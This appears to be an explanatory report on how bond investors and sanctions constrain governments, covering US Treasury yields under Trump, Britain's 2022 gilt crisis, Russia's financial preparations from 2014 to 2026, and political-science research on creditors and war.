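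Yields rose again on 21 April, when Trump was threatening to remove Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. The 30-year yield headed back towards its April high of 4.99%, according to *Bond Market Update*. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In May he cut the tariff on China after talks in Geneva. By then American importers were cancelling orders and China was restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The bond market was at most one of several reasons for the cut.

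Investors had no comparable success with the budget. In May 2025 the rating agency Moody's downgraded the United States, citing its debts, and the 30-year yield rose above 5%. Congress still passed Trump's tax and spending law, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected to add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years.

### Britain's reversal in 2022

Britain had given way to market pressure much more completely three years earlier. On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, Prime Minister Liz Truss's finance minister, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. The government had just promised to subsidize household energy bills, and it published no independent forecast for the public finances. Within three trading days the yield on 30-year government bonds (gilts) rose from about 3.8% to 5%. The pound fell from about $1.13 to a record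 low near $1.03.

Britain had a floating currency, owed its debts in pounds and had many years before most of them fell due, so the government could have waited, but pension funds could not. Many had used borrowed money and derivatives to make the value of their assets move in line with the pensions they owed, a practice called liability-driven investment. When gilts fell, lenders demanded collateral immediately. The funds sold gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further and led lenders to demand more collateral. Research at the Bank of England later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to these forced sales.

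On 28 September the Bank offered to buy gilts until 14 October, and it bought £19.3 billion in total. This stopped the spiral but gave the government a deadline. Truss abandoned a tax cut for the highest earners on 3 October, when many of her MPs opposed it. On 14 October, the last day of the purchases, she dismissed Kwarteng and dropped another large tax cut. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled almost everything else three days later, and Truss resigned on 20 October. Choe and Rugaber (2026), in *An alarmed bond market gets the Trump administration to act again*, say the bond market helped make her Britain's shortest-serving prime minister.

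The collapse of Truss's party in the opinion polls also mattered. Truss blamed the pension funds and the Bank for the crisis. The funds explain much of its severity, but the budget set off the sales, and investors had good reason to object to borrowing on that scale when inflation was about 10%.

Britain's yields rose more than twice as far in 2022 as America's did in April 2025, and the pound fell at the same time. Truss also had to satisfy members of Parliament who could remove her, whereas Trump had a fixed term. The Bank of England's deadline left her little time to wait for markets to calm. In both countries, investors' borrowing turned an unpopular policy into a market emergency within days, but American funds could still borrow, while British pension funds ran short of cash.

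### Governing with the bond market in mind

The Trump administration became more careful after April. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen bank executives and asset managers later in 2025. *Η εύθραυστη ειρήνη αξίας $30 τρισ* reported that officials had adjusted policies and messages to avoid another rout. The Treasury privately asked investors how the market would react to five candidates for chairman of the Federal Reserve. The investors said the market would react badly to Kevin Hassett, a close adviser to the president. Trump eventually chose Kevin Warsh.

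Investors may therefore have influenced an important appointment without selling anything. Trump could have had other reasons for preferring Warsh, so the appointment is weaker evidence than the tariff pause. If investors did sway him, it was an example of the deterrence that Grant and Keohane describe.

### The Greenland tariffs, January 2026

On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs of 10% from 1 February and 25% from June unless the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. European governments suspended talks on an existing trade truce and prepared more than $100 billion of their own tariffs. Dolan (2026), in *Dicey US treasuries may force Trump to rethink tariff threats*, warned that the dispute could spread to investment restrictions and to Europe's vast holdings of American shares and bonds. Using such restrictions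 would have been financial coercion, but no government used them.

American markets were closed on Monday for a holiday. On Tuesday 20 January, shares, Treasuries and the dollar fell together. The 30-year yield rose by more than 0.1 percentage points to nearly 4.95%, its highest since early September, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The same report attributes part of this to a sharp fall in Japanese government bonds that day. Treasuries were already down when a Danish pension fund announced that it would sell all its holdings of them. Their prices then fell further before partly recovering.

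The fund, AkademikerPension, held about $100 million of Treasuries. In *Trump Trade Wars To Capital Wars*, Mishra (2026) compares this with a market of $30.8 trillion, so the sale was about one dollar in every 300,000. The fund's investment chief, Anders Schelde, said the main reason was poor American government finances and that the decision was not directly related to the dispute (The Nightly, *Danish pension fund to sell $US100 million in Treasuries*), but he also mentioned Greenland as a factor (Torre News, *Major Danish pension fund to exit US Treasuries*). Another Danish fund, Laerernes Pension, had already reduced its holdings. Jack McIntyre, a portfolio manager quoted by The Edge Singapore, called the sale symbolic and thought Japanese bonds mattered more.

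When asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos about European selling, Bessent dismissed Denmark's holdings as irrelevant. Trump nevertheless withdrew the threat on Wednesday evening. He said he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had agreed on the framework of a future deal on Greenland and the Arctic, but published no terms. Earlier that day he had ruled out taking the island by force. Denmark had not agreed to give up sovereignty.

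The market's part in Trump's retreat is uncertain. He retreated a day after the sales, and Dolan had pointed out that higher yields would raise mortgage rates before that year's congressional elections. But the fall was much smaller than in April 2025, Japan had caused some of it, and no insider account as detailed as CNN's links it to the decision. Trump also faced European retaliation and opposition to his plan within NATO and among some Republicans. Calling off the tariffs did not immediately restore confidence. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the dollar was still falling and that large investors in northern Europe were reconsidering their American assets.

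### Higher yields and no retreat

Yields soon rose well above the level that had alarmed officials in April 2025. The ten-year yield was 3.97% just before the United States and Israel began a war with Iran at the end of February 2026, according to Choe and Rugaber. It passed 4.70% in August, as the war raised oil prices and investors worried about government debt around the world. On 19 August Bessent said the Treasury would more than double its purchases of its own long-term bonds.

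Such buybacks reduce the supply of long-term bonds and can lower their yields. But the government runs a deficit, so the Treasury must borrow to pay for them, and much of its new debt falls due sooner. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, said the operation changed almost nothing fundamental, because the government still had large deficits and technology companies were selling huge amounts of bonds to pay for AI data centres. Yields fell that day, but in September they rose again even after Bessent announced a $6 billion buyback, according to Collection Industry News' *Bond market rebuffs US treasury’s plan to buy back $6bn*.

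The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that month. According to The Business Times' *US Treasuries yields fall from 2002 high as oil prices dip*, the ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2002 in early October and was still 5.27% after a small fall. Bessent promised that growth and spending restraint would soon start "bending that curve" of government borrowing. Gareth Berry, a strategist at the bank Macquarie, replied that "a stated ambition is not a plan".

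The pressure did not end the war either. On 12 November Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal with Iran. The Business Times reported in *US Treasury yields rise after Trump comments raise concerns of Iran escalation* that yields rose that day, partly because traders expected more attacks.

Yields had risen by about 1.3 percentage points in just over seven months, compared with half a point in two days in April 2025. A slow rise gives leveraged funds time to adjust and gives officials no obvious moment to act. The causes of this rise were also harder to remove than a tariff, which Trump could suspend with one social media post. He could not cut the deficit that way, and even peace with Iran would not have brought inflation down immediately.

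Investors did not abandon American assets either. In the week to 13 November, the ten-year yield rose by 0.3 percentage points to 5.14% and the dollar rose to its highest level since May 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026). Both usually rise in response to inflation and expected interest-rate increases. In October, Treasuries had even regained some of their role as a refuge. When worries about AI companies pushed the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, down 5.5% in a week, investors bought Treasuries and the ten-year yield fell by 0.17 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026).

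### Debt, interest and foreign holdings

By the end of September 2026 the federal government owed $40.2 trillion, including debt to its own trust funds. Debt held by the public was 100% of GDP, the highest since 1946, and the year's deficit was 6.2% of GDP, according to IBTimes UK's *US Debt Surges 105% in a Decade to $40.2T* (2026). Net interest had risen to $1.05 trillion from $352 billion five years earlier and exceeded spending on national defence, according to calculations from Treasury data in Anadolu Agency's *ABD'nin 1 trilyon doları aşan faiz faturası bütçeyi zorluyor* (2026).

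The burden is still manageable because the government pays much less on its existing debt than on new borrowing. Collection Industry News' *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (2026) puts the average interest rate on the debt at 3.53% and economic growth at about 6% before adjusting for inflation. Interest costs about 3.2% of GDP, and the primary deficit, which excludes interest, is roughly 3%. With these figures, Blanchard's equation shows debt rising from 100% of GDP to only about 100.7% in a year. If the government paid 5.1% on all its debt and growth slowed to 4%, the ratio would rise to about 104%.

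More than $10 trillion of the debt, about a third of the amount held by the public, falls due within a year, so the average interest rate on it will rise fairly quickly. In February, the CBO forecast that interest costs would reach $2.1 trillion a year by 2036. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that yields one percentage point above that forecast would raise the figure to $2.8 trillion, or 5.9% of GDP. Padhraic Garvey, an analyst at the bank ING, told Anadolu Agency that interest was already 12% of federal spending but had not yet become destabilizing.

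Foreigners held $9.24 trillion of Treasuries in September 2026, down from a record $9.49 trillion in February. Japan had $1.06 trillion, Britain $985 billion and China $564 billion, according to Reuters' *Foreign holdings of US Treasuries fall in September*. Many of the bonds counted as Britain's belong to investors elsewhere who keep them in London. Foreigners bought $81 billion more Treasuries than they sold in September, but the total still fell by about $75 billion because the bonds lost value.

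China's recorded holdings were $731 billion in June 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* (2026), so they fell by 23% in 15 months. China may have moved some of these bonds to accounts in other countries instead of selling them. Mint's *Foreign Holdings of US Treasuries Decline by Most Since March* cites analysts who think China trades partly through Canada and keeps bonds in Belgium. Japan probably sold some of its Treasuries to buy yen when the currency was at a four-decade low, not to put pressure on Washington.

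Governments and investors in countries that usually vote with the United States at the United Nations bought a net $174 billion of longer-term Treasuries between January and August 2026, over 60% less than a year earlier, according to UA.News' *US-aligned countries cut Treasury purchases by over 60%* (2026). Foreign holders own less than a third of the Treasury market, down from a peak of 52% in 2012. Private investors, who respond more to yields than central banks do, now hold about 70% of federal debt, close to the highest share since 1990.

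## Russia's preparation for financial isolation, 2014–2026

The United States depends on investors and has never seriously tried to do without them. Russia began trying in 2014, after Western governments imposed sanctions over its annexation of Crimea. It used ordinary means such as taxes, currency reserves and import bans rather than AI. When it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it had little public debt and more than $600 billion of reserves. Western governments froze almost half of those reserves within days, but Russia continued the war.

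### The crisis of 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The first sanctions were mild, mostly travel bans and asset freezes. After a Russian missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over the war zone in July, the United States and the European Union (EU) went much further. They barred Western investors from lending to five state banks for more than 90 days, later 30, and soon extended the restrictions to oil companies such as Rosneft. This financial coercion worked by forbidding private lenders to renew loans. Korhonen (2019), in *Economic Sanctions on Russia and Their Effects*, thinks the limits on borrowing were perhaps the most significant measure.

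Oil prices then more than halved between July and December, according to the World Bank's *Russia Economic Report 33*. Oil and gas made up about two-thirds of Russia's goods exports and brought in half of federal tax revenue, so the country was earning far fewer dollars just as its companies needed more to repay foreign loans. About $35 billion of foreign debt fell due in December alone, and the World Bank's *Russia Monthly Economic Developments* describes banks and firms hoarding foreign currency to repay it. Households bought $18.2 billion of foreign cash in the last three months of the year, according to the World Bank.

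Net capital outflow reached $151.5 billion in 2014, up from $61 billion the year before. The central bank spent $107.5 billion of its reserves despite a trade surplus of $185.6 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Record $150 Billion Fled Russia in 2014* (2015). In November it let the rouble float, earlier than planned. On 15 December the rouble had its largest one-day fall since 1998. Early the next morning the bank raised its key interest rate from 10.5% to 17%, Fortune (2014) reported, bringing the year's increase to 11.5 percentage points. By the World Bank's figures, the rouble lost 46% of its value against the dollar.

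Russia caused some of the damage itself by banning most Western food in retaliation. The central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, expected inflation of about 10% for the year. In *Statement by Bank of Russia Governor Elvira S. Nabiullina* (2014), she attributed 2.3 percentage points of this to trade restrictions and other problems in the food market.

Russia did not reverse its policy on Ukraine. It kept Crimea, and two months after the emergency rate rise the separatists captured the town of Debaltseve with Russian support. But Western governments may not have expected a reversal. Korhonen cites the analyst Nigel Gould-Davies, who argued that these governments wanted to deter further aggression, condemn what Russia had done and make a settlement more attractive. Korhonen thought in 2019 that sanctions had probably prevented something worse, but they did not prevent Russia's full-scale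 invasion in 2022.

### How much damage the sanctions did

In 2015 the IMF estimated that sanctions and Russia's food ban had immediately cost 1% to 1.5% of GDP, and that the loss could reach 9% over several years, according to The Moscow Times' *IMF Says Western Sanctions Could Cut 9 Percent Off Russia's GDP* (2015). The IMF's later estimate, in *Russian Federation 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019), was far lower. The report compared actual growth, which averaged 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018, with the IMF's October 2013 forecast, then used two models of the world economy to explain the shortfall of about two percentage points a year.

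Sanctions reduced Russia's growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year and cheaper oil by 0.6, according to a summary of the IMF's estimates by BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's research institute. Korhonen puts the oil effect at 0.7. Higher interest rates, budget cuts and tighter credit explained another 0.3 points. The IMF attributed the remaining half of the shortfall to Russia's older economic problems or to errors in its forecast. Over five years, sanctions therefore reduced GDP by roughly 1% and cheaper oil by about 3%. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the Russian economist Evsey Gurvich thought the sanctions effect was larger, at 0.3 to 0.4 points a year.

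Oil prices also explain most of the rouble's fall, according to *The Ruble between the hammer and the anvil* (Dreger, Fidrmuc and colleagues, 2015). The paper compared daily exchange rates with oil prices and an index of sanctions, separating expected sanctions from surprises. It found that unexpected sanctions mainly made the currency more volatile.

These estimates treat the two shocks as separate, although they probably made each other worse. A firm that loses oil revenue would normally borrow to get through the slump, but sanctions stopped many Russian firms from doing so. If oil had stayed above $100 a barrel, the same firms could have repaid their foreign loans much more easily.

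### What Russia did to protect itself

From February 2017, whenever Russian oil sold for more than $40 a barrel, the finance ministry saved the extra tax revenue by buying foreign currency. Oil averaged about $70 in 2018, so the ministry saved much of that year's revenue. The government also raised value-added tax (VAT) and the pension age. The federal budget moved from a deficit of 3.4% of GDP in 2016 to a surplus of 2.6% in 2018, and IMF figures show reserves rising from $378 billion to $469 billion, enough to pay for 16 months of imports. By early 2022 reserves were about $640 billion and public debt was below 20% of GDP, so the government hardly needed foreign lenders.

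Russia also moved out of dollars. Russia's recorded holdings of US Treasuries fell from $96 billion to $15 billion in two months in the spring of 2018, as the United States imposed new sanctions. At the start of 2022 the central bank held only 11% of its reserves in dollars, with 34% in euros, 17% in Chinese yuan and 22% in gold, which it kept in Russia. This mix offered good protection against the United States acting alone.

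In 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several sanctioned banks. Russia responded by creating a national system for processing card payments and its own card, Mir. It also set up a messaging network as a substitute for SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

Sanctions themselves reduced Russia's exposure to foreign lenders. Russian banks' foreign debt fell from $214 billion in March 2014 to $74 billion in September 2019. Korhonen notes that they found no replacement lenders, because banks elsewhere feared the US Treasury would blacklist them. By cutting off this credit in 2014, Western governments used up much of the leverage they would otherwise have had in 2022.

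Import substitution, the policy of replacing foreign goods with Russian ones, achieved less. Farmers and food companies produced more of some goods, but shoppers had less choice and paid more. Industry still relied on imported machinery, aircraft and computer chips. The Moscow Times (2018) reported analysts' view that building up reserves had made Russia more resilient but slowed its growth, while the Kremlin continued to say that sanctions had not affected its foreign policy.

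### February to April 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the United States, the EU, Britain and Canada announced that they would block the Russian central bank's access to the reserves it kept with them, and Japan soon joined. Together they froze about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's reserves. Holding euros instead of dollars had not protected the reserves, because Europe took part in the freeze. Russia could still use its gold and yuan.

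On 28 February 2022 the central bank raised its key rate from 9.5% to 20%. The government ordered exporters to sell 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles within three days. It restricted transfers abroad and stopped foreigners from selling Russian securities. In March the central bank limited cash withdrawals from foreign-currency accounts to $10,000. It also imposed a fee on buying foreign currency, which was 12% for most of the time it was in force.

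The rouble then quickly lost half its value, returned to its pre-war level within a few weeks and gained another 30% by June. It later weakened gradually and settled about 20% below where it had started. In *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate*, Itskhoki and Mukhin (2025), who describe these movements, disagree both with observers who took the recovery as proof that sanctions had failed and with those who thought the capital controls had made the exchange rate meaningless.

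In their model, exports and official reserves were the only large sources of dollars for importers and savers, because foreign investors had gone and Russians were largely cut off from markets abroad. Suppose exporters bring in $50 billion a month, importers need $35 billion and savers want $15 billion. If frightened savers suddenly want $30 billion and the central bank has no reserves to sell, the rouble must fall until total demand drops to $50 billion. If sanctions then reduce imports to $20 billion, the rouble can return to its old rate, because importers and savers together want only $50 billion. Russians are still worse off, because they have fewer foreign goods.

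The rouble's strength was therefore a poor measure of how well Russia was coping. Sanctions strengthen the rouble when they cut imports and weaken it when they cut exports, but in the model both kinds can do the same harm to consumption and government revenue.

Itskhoki and Mukhin find that the loss of the frozen money by itself weakened the rouble by only 3%. At 3% interest, $300 billion earns $9 billion a year, which is small next to the roughly $550 billion of goods and services Russia exported in 2021. The freeze probably had a much larger indirect effect, because the central bank could not sell those reserves to the savers who were rushing into dollars. The capital controls partly made up for this, since the fee discouraged people from buying dollars and the other rules kept money from leaving.

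By 8 April the central bank judged it safe to start cutting its interest rate. In June Russia defaulted on its foreign-currency bonds because sanctions blocked the payments. A default like this normally shuts a government out of foreign markets, but Russia was already shut out and had planned for that.

### Reserves or exports

Russia had spent years accumulating savings, but in 2022 its exports protected it more. A comparison with 2014 helps to show this.

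| | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price | More than halved from July to December | Rose sharply after the invasion |
| Reserves | All available, and the central bank spent $107.5 billion | Nearly half frozen |
| Capital controls | No formal ones | Strict from the first week |
| Emergency interest rate | 17% | 20% |
| Rouble | Lost 46% of its value | Recovered within weeks |

The rouble collapsed in 2014 even though the central bank could use all its reserves. In 2022 the bank lost access to nearly half of them and Russia faced much harsher sanctions, but the rouble recovered. Capital controls explain some of the difference, especially in March, when the panic was worst, but they could not supply dollars. Those came from oil and gas exports, whose prices the war had driven up. Russia's current account surplus in 2022 was well over $200 billion, equal to most of the reserves that Western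 governments had frozen.

The sanctioning governments could have tried to stop these earnings but chose not to for most of 2022. Itskhoki and Mukhin write in an earlier paper that these governments did not restrict exports in earnest for the first eight months. Europe relied on Russian gas and feared a recession without it. When the EU removed several large Russian banks from SWIFT, it spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. Humphrey could refuse Britain a loan in 1956 with almost no harm to the United States, whereas a European government that stopped buying Russian gas would have had to ration gas to its own factories.

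This protection lasts only as long as customers need the product. The EU banned most seaborne Russian crude in December 2022 and has heavily cut its imports of Russian gas. The pipelines to Europe cannot carry gas to Asia, so Russia lost much of its gas business. It could redirect its oil by ship, but Indian and Chinese buyers knew it had few other customers and demanded large discounts.

Russia could still use the savings that other governments could not freeze. Gold and yuan in the National Welfare Fund, where the government keeps its surplus oil revenue, helped cover wartime deficits. Low debt also helped because the government had little to repay to foreign lenders. The reserves held abroad were the weakest part of the plan. They protected Russia from a fall in the oil price or a loss of investor confidence, but the governments that issued the currencies could freeze them.

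### The economy in late 2026

Russia's economy shrank by less than 1.5% in 2022 and grew by more than 4% in each of the next two years, mostly because the government spent heavily on the war. Factories and the army competed for workers, prices rose quickly, and the central bank raised its key rate to 21% in October 2024. Growth then slowed to about 1% in 2025. The bank forecast growth of 0.5% to 1% for 2026, with annual inflation at 6.8% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Russia Holds 14% Rate as 2026 Inflation Outlook Rises* (2026).

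The key rate was still 14% that month. In her statement of 23 October 2026, Nabiullina said the government's new budget was slightly tighter than the bank had assumed, which would normally have allowed a further cut. But a temporary loss of production capacity threatened to keep prices rising for longer than expected. Vedomosti's *ЦБ допустил повышение ключевой ставки* (2026) reports that the bank said in November it might raise the rate if inflation did not slow.

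The government now collects much less from oil and gas and more from taxes on consumers. According to Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, as reported by the news site LB.ua (2026), oil and gas revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell by 17.2% from a year earlier to 5.5 trillion roubles, while VAT receipts rose by 27.4% to 13.5 trillion after an increase in the tax rate. Oil and gas supplied about 18% of federal revenue, compared with half in 2014. This shift has made the government less vulnerable to the oil price, at the expense of Russian households.

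Spending grew faster than revenue. The finance ministry expects a deficit of about 7.3 trillion roubles for the year, or 3.2% of GDP, twice the planned share. The Moscow Times' *Government Submits 3-Year Budget to State Duma* (2026) puts the deficit at $88 billion and attributes the increase to the war.

China has replaced Europe as Russia's main economic partner, on less equal terms. Their trade reached a record of about $245 billion in 2024, more than double the 2020 total. That was about a third of Russia's foreign trade but only 4% of China's. American officials said that about 90% of the microelectronics Russia imported in 2023 came from China. Beijing therefore controls a chokepoint in the Russian war economy and can also bargain hard over the price of oil and gas, as it did in the earlier deals that Drezner described.

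Russia has not fully escaped American pressure. After the United States threatened in December 2023 to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, even in yuan, because they needed access to dollars more than Russian customers.

Like the autocracies that Grant and Keohane considered very hard to hold accountable, Russia can finance itself, but it still needs a great deal from abroad. Its preparations weakened financial pressure enough for it to keep fighting, but left it dependent on fewer countries. Isolation was still costly, and Itskhoki and Mukhin estimate that two and a half years of sanctions were equivalent to a permanent 0.9% cut in Russian consumption and reduced long-run government revenue by about 4%.

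### The case for slow pressure

Supporters argue that sanctions were always likely to work gradually, by reducing what Russia could afford. *Impact of sanctions. December 2022* (2022), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, reported that Russian industry looked stable but that oil and gas revenue was falling and strain on the budget was growing. It forecast that the economy would shrink by 3% to 4% that year, 8 to 10 percentage points worse than forecasts made before the war. Lichfield (2022), in *Windfall*, also thought that high energy income had cushioned Russia and that the country would soon have to manage with less.

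Both were too pessimistic about the next two years, but the budget now looks more like the one they described. The readily spendable part of the National Welfare Fund has fallen to 1.7% of GDP, from roughly 7% before the invasion. According to LB.ua, Ukraine's intelligence service thinks Russia's financial reserves could run short in early 2028 unless the government raises taxes or cuts social spending. Ukraine has an obvious interest in such a forecast, and Russia can do both. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov says about 1 trillion roubles may go into the fund this year if energy markets allow, according to Para's *Rusya'nın bütçe gelirleri 2026 hedeflerini aştı* (2026).

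Siluanov has also acknowledged pressure from lenders inside Russia. In a November speech, he said the state was borrowing at 16.5% to 17%, well above the central bank's 14%, and that investors wanted a smaller deficit (Sabah, *Rusya Maliye Bakanlığı'ndan petrol fiyatları açıklaması*, 2026). Russia had shut out foreign bondholders, but its domestic lenders still charge more when the government borrows heavily, even though they are mostly banks, many of them state-owned, and capital controls leave them few alternatives.

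The government can bear these rates for some time because it has so little debt. Under Blanchard's equation, if debt is 20% of GDP, close to Russia's level, the economy grows by 8% a year before adjusting for inflation, and the government pays 16.75% on all its debt, it would need a primary surplus of about 1.6% of GDP to keep the debt-to-GDP ratio steady. With debt at 100% of GDP, as in the United States, it would need about 8%. Even so, Russia expects its annual debt costs to rise from $56.7 billion in 2027 to $70.5 billion in 2029.

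The limits are already affecting other spending. The 2027 budget holds total spending at its 2026 level in roubles, which is a cut after inflation, and raises taxes again. According to Kommersant's *Бюджет подморозило* (2026), this suggests that the authorities see little room to keep expanding the budget. Denar's *Дефицитот во рускиот буџет продолжува да расте* (2026) reports that the interior minister told parliament a lack of money was causing a serious police staff shortage.

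Sanctions are only partly responsible for Russia's high inflation and interest rates. Both would have been high anyway, because Russia was fighting an expensive war with too few workers. The argument for slow pressure would be stronger if the government had cut back on the war, but it has squeezed other spending instead. Denar reports that the government plans to spend about 50 trillion roubles on the war over the next three years.

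## What investors punish, and on whose behalf

Russia's finance minister said the country's lenders wanted a smaller deficit, which did not require ending the war. Research suggests that investors typically watch for a few threats to their own money, and that they care how a government treats foreigners mainly when that becomes one of those threats.

### What bond investors watch

In 1997 Layna Mosley, then a doctoral student in political science, wrote to professional investors in London and Frankfurt asking for interviews. Studies had suggested that financial markets disliked left-wing governments and made it hard for them to carry out their policies, and she wanted to know whether investors thought this way. She interviewed investors from January to June 1997 and again in autumn 1998, just after the Asian financial crisis (Mosley 2019, *Room to Move*).

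The investors told Mosley that in rich democracies they followed a few broad indicators, chiefly inflation and the government deficit as a share of GDP. They cared little about how a government divided its spending, so two governments with deficits of 3% of GDP would look much the same to them even if one spent the money on pensions and the other on its army. Mosley also compared interest rates across developed democracies and over time to see what went with higher borrowing costs, and the results largely agreed with the interviews. She concluded that market pressure on these governments was strong but narrow.

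Investors look at the politics of poorer countries in more detail because their governments default more often. Someone who holds the bonds of 20 rich governments doesn't expect any of them to default, so the main danger is inflation, and studying each country's labour laws would take time and earn nothing.

Mosley could interview only people who agreed to meet her, and she later thought she should have reported who had refused. Investors may also have overstated their neutrality, although the interest-rate data make this less likely. Rating agencies, which grade governments' ability and willingness to repay, seem to look more closely at the welfare state than investors do. *Entitlements in the crosshairs* found that generous entitlement programmes substantially lowered the ratings of advanced industrial countries, while spending on services such as health and education had no consistent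 effect. Entitlements commit a government to payments for decades, so the agencies may still be thinking mainly about future deficits.

Governments do not always respond to this pressure. Tytell and Wei (2015), in *Global Capital Flows and National Policy Choices*, found that financial globalization had led countries to pursue lower inflation but had not reduced budget deficits. A central bank can lower inflation without asking parliament, but reducing a deficit requires politicians to vote for higher taxes or lower spending.

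The United States is an extreme case. Mosley writes in *Exorbitant Politics*, a later essay using data up to August 2025, that investors had done little to make Washington reduce its deficit or respect the rule of law. She says markets had stayed relatively calm about several abuses, including the use of the Justice Department against political opponents. She expected a stronger reaction if Trump interfered further with the Federal Reserve. This fits what investors had told her in 1997, because politically motivated prosecutions usually don't cost bondholders money, while a central bank that takes orders from the president will probably allow more inflation, which does.

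### Bankers and war

War brings much of what bondholders fear, including deficits, inflation and restrictions on moving money. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argues in *Appeasing Bankers* (2008) that financiers dread war for these practical reasons, not out of idealism. He finds the same caution in very different countries, in cases from the Spanish-American War of 1898 to the Falklands War of 1982.

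Interwar France shows how financiers' caution about war can weaken a threatened country without restraining the country that threatens it. France kept the franc tied to gold until September 1936, years after Britain and the United States had devalued. French bankers and the central bank wanted balanced budgets to protect the currency, which left less money for rearmament. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, French commanders said that any serious response required a general mobilization, which would have been expensive and might have forced France off gold. The government did not mobilize. It was also influenced by an election weeks away, Britain's unwillingness to fight, and the French army's overestimate of the German force. Still, the introduction to Kirshner's book, *What Does Finance Want?* (2007), treats France as a country whose bankers urged caution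 when its interests seemed to call for firmness.

Kirshner's evidence is about what bankers want, not what they can achieve. British bankers did not support their political ally Margaret Thatcher over the Falklands, but she sent the fleet anyway. In Japan, nationalists and army officers murdered two men who had tried to limit military spending as finance minister, Junnosuke Inoue in 1932 and Korekiyo Takahashi in 1936. Bankers who would have preferred peace may still lend once a war has started. In 1915 the American bank J.P. Morgan arranged a $500 million loan for Britain and France.

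### Cheap credit and the decision to fight

A state can become more dangerous when lenders trust it. The political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argued in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) that liberal states have an edge in long rivalries because they can borrow more, and at lower interest rates. They reason that a king who can refuse to repay has to offer high interest to make up for the risk of default, whereas a government whose creditors can punish it through parliament is a safer borrower.

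Schultz and Weingast developed the theory through historical cases, including Britain's long contest with France in the 18th century. Earlier work by Weingast and the economist Douglass North shows how much government borrowing changed after the revolution of 1688 strengthened the English parliament. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on a loan in 1693 and 3% by 1739, so the same interest payments could support more than four times as much debt. War drove the early borrowing, and factors besides parliament, such as the growth of London's financial market, helped lower interest rates. Still, if the theory is right, making a state answer to its creditors allowed it to afford more war.

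The advantage may not extend to poorer democracies. In a blog post on the debate, Kalyanpur describes the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh's finding that democracies in the developing world were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and did not systematically pay lower interest. Many of these democracies' creditors live abroad and cannot vote in them.

Political scientist Matthew DiGiuseppe tested the link between credit and war more directly in *The Fiscal Autonomy of Deciders* (2015). He reasoned that taxpayers normally restrain leaders by objecting to the cost of a war, but leaders with affordable credit can postpone that cost. He found that creditworthy states were more likely on average to start conflicts and that their behaviour also varied more.

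To estimate this, he used a heteroskedastic probit model. An ordinary probit model gives each state a score based on its characteristics and converts the score into a probability using the bell curve:

probability of starting a conflict = Φ(score / σ)

Φ is the share of the bell curve that lies below a given value, and σ is the spread of the influences the model leaves out. An ordinary model sets σ at 1 for every state, but DiGiuseppe's allows it to vary. If a state's score is −2.5 and σ is 1, its chance of starting a conflict is about 0.6%. If credit raises σ to 1.2 with the same score, the chance rises to about 1.9%. A wider spread makes rare events more common, even if most creditworthy states remain peaceful.

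The greater variation supports his explanation, because credit gives leaders freedom and only some want to use it for war. But creditworthy states also tend to be richer and better armed, and researchers can control only for the differences they measure. DiGiuseppe (2015) found that better credit was associated with higher military spending, and that the effect was about as large as that of a country's regime type.

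Voters' reactions may explain part of this. Sarah Kreps and Gustavo Flores-Macías found that Americans support wars more when the government pays for them with debt instead of taxes, according to Matt Grossmann, who hosts a podcast for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Johnson feared in 1965 that raising taxes would weaken support for war, and Bush avoided that reaction by borrowing for Iraq.

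Credit can also help keep the peace. In the model in *War with Sovereign Debt* (Krainin, Ramsay and Wang), access to capital markets makes peace more likely, although preventive war remains possible. A rising power could, for example, borrow against its future income to compensate a rival that might otherwise attack while still stronger. Whether the rising power can afford this depends on the price of its debt, which varies with general interest rates and its own risk of default.

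These findings are compatible with Kirshner's if what matters is whether a particular war would make borrowing more expensive. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and plans a war costing 1% of GDP a year. If lenders are unconcerned, it can borrow the first year's cost at 4% and pay only 0.04% of GDP a year in extra interest. If the war frightens lenders into demanding one more percentage point on all its debt, its interest bill will eventually rise by 1% of GDP a year, as much as the war costs. A government with a low interest rate can therefore easily finance a war that doesn't worry lenders, but has a reason to avoid one that would raise its rate.

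A government that has already lost its credit has less to protect. Sperandei (2013) finds no common pattern in how states responded to financial crises. Britain gave up expansionist plans after the crises of 1720 and 1901–05, but the Ottoman Empire kept pursuing its military ambitions after its debt crisis of 1875–76. Japan, Germany and Italy became more aggressive during and after the world financial crisis of 1927–33. Restricting a dangerous state's credit may therefore limit what it can spend but not make it more cautious.

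### Accountability without an explanation

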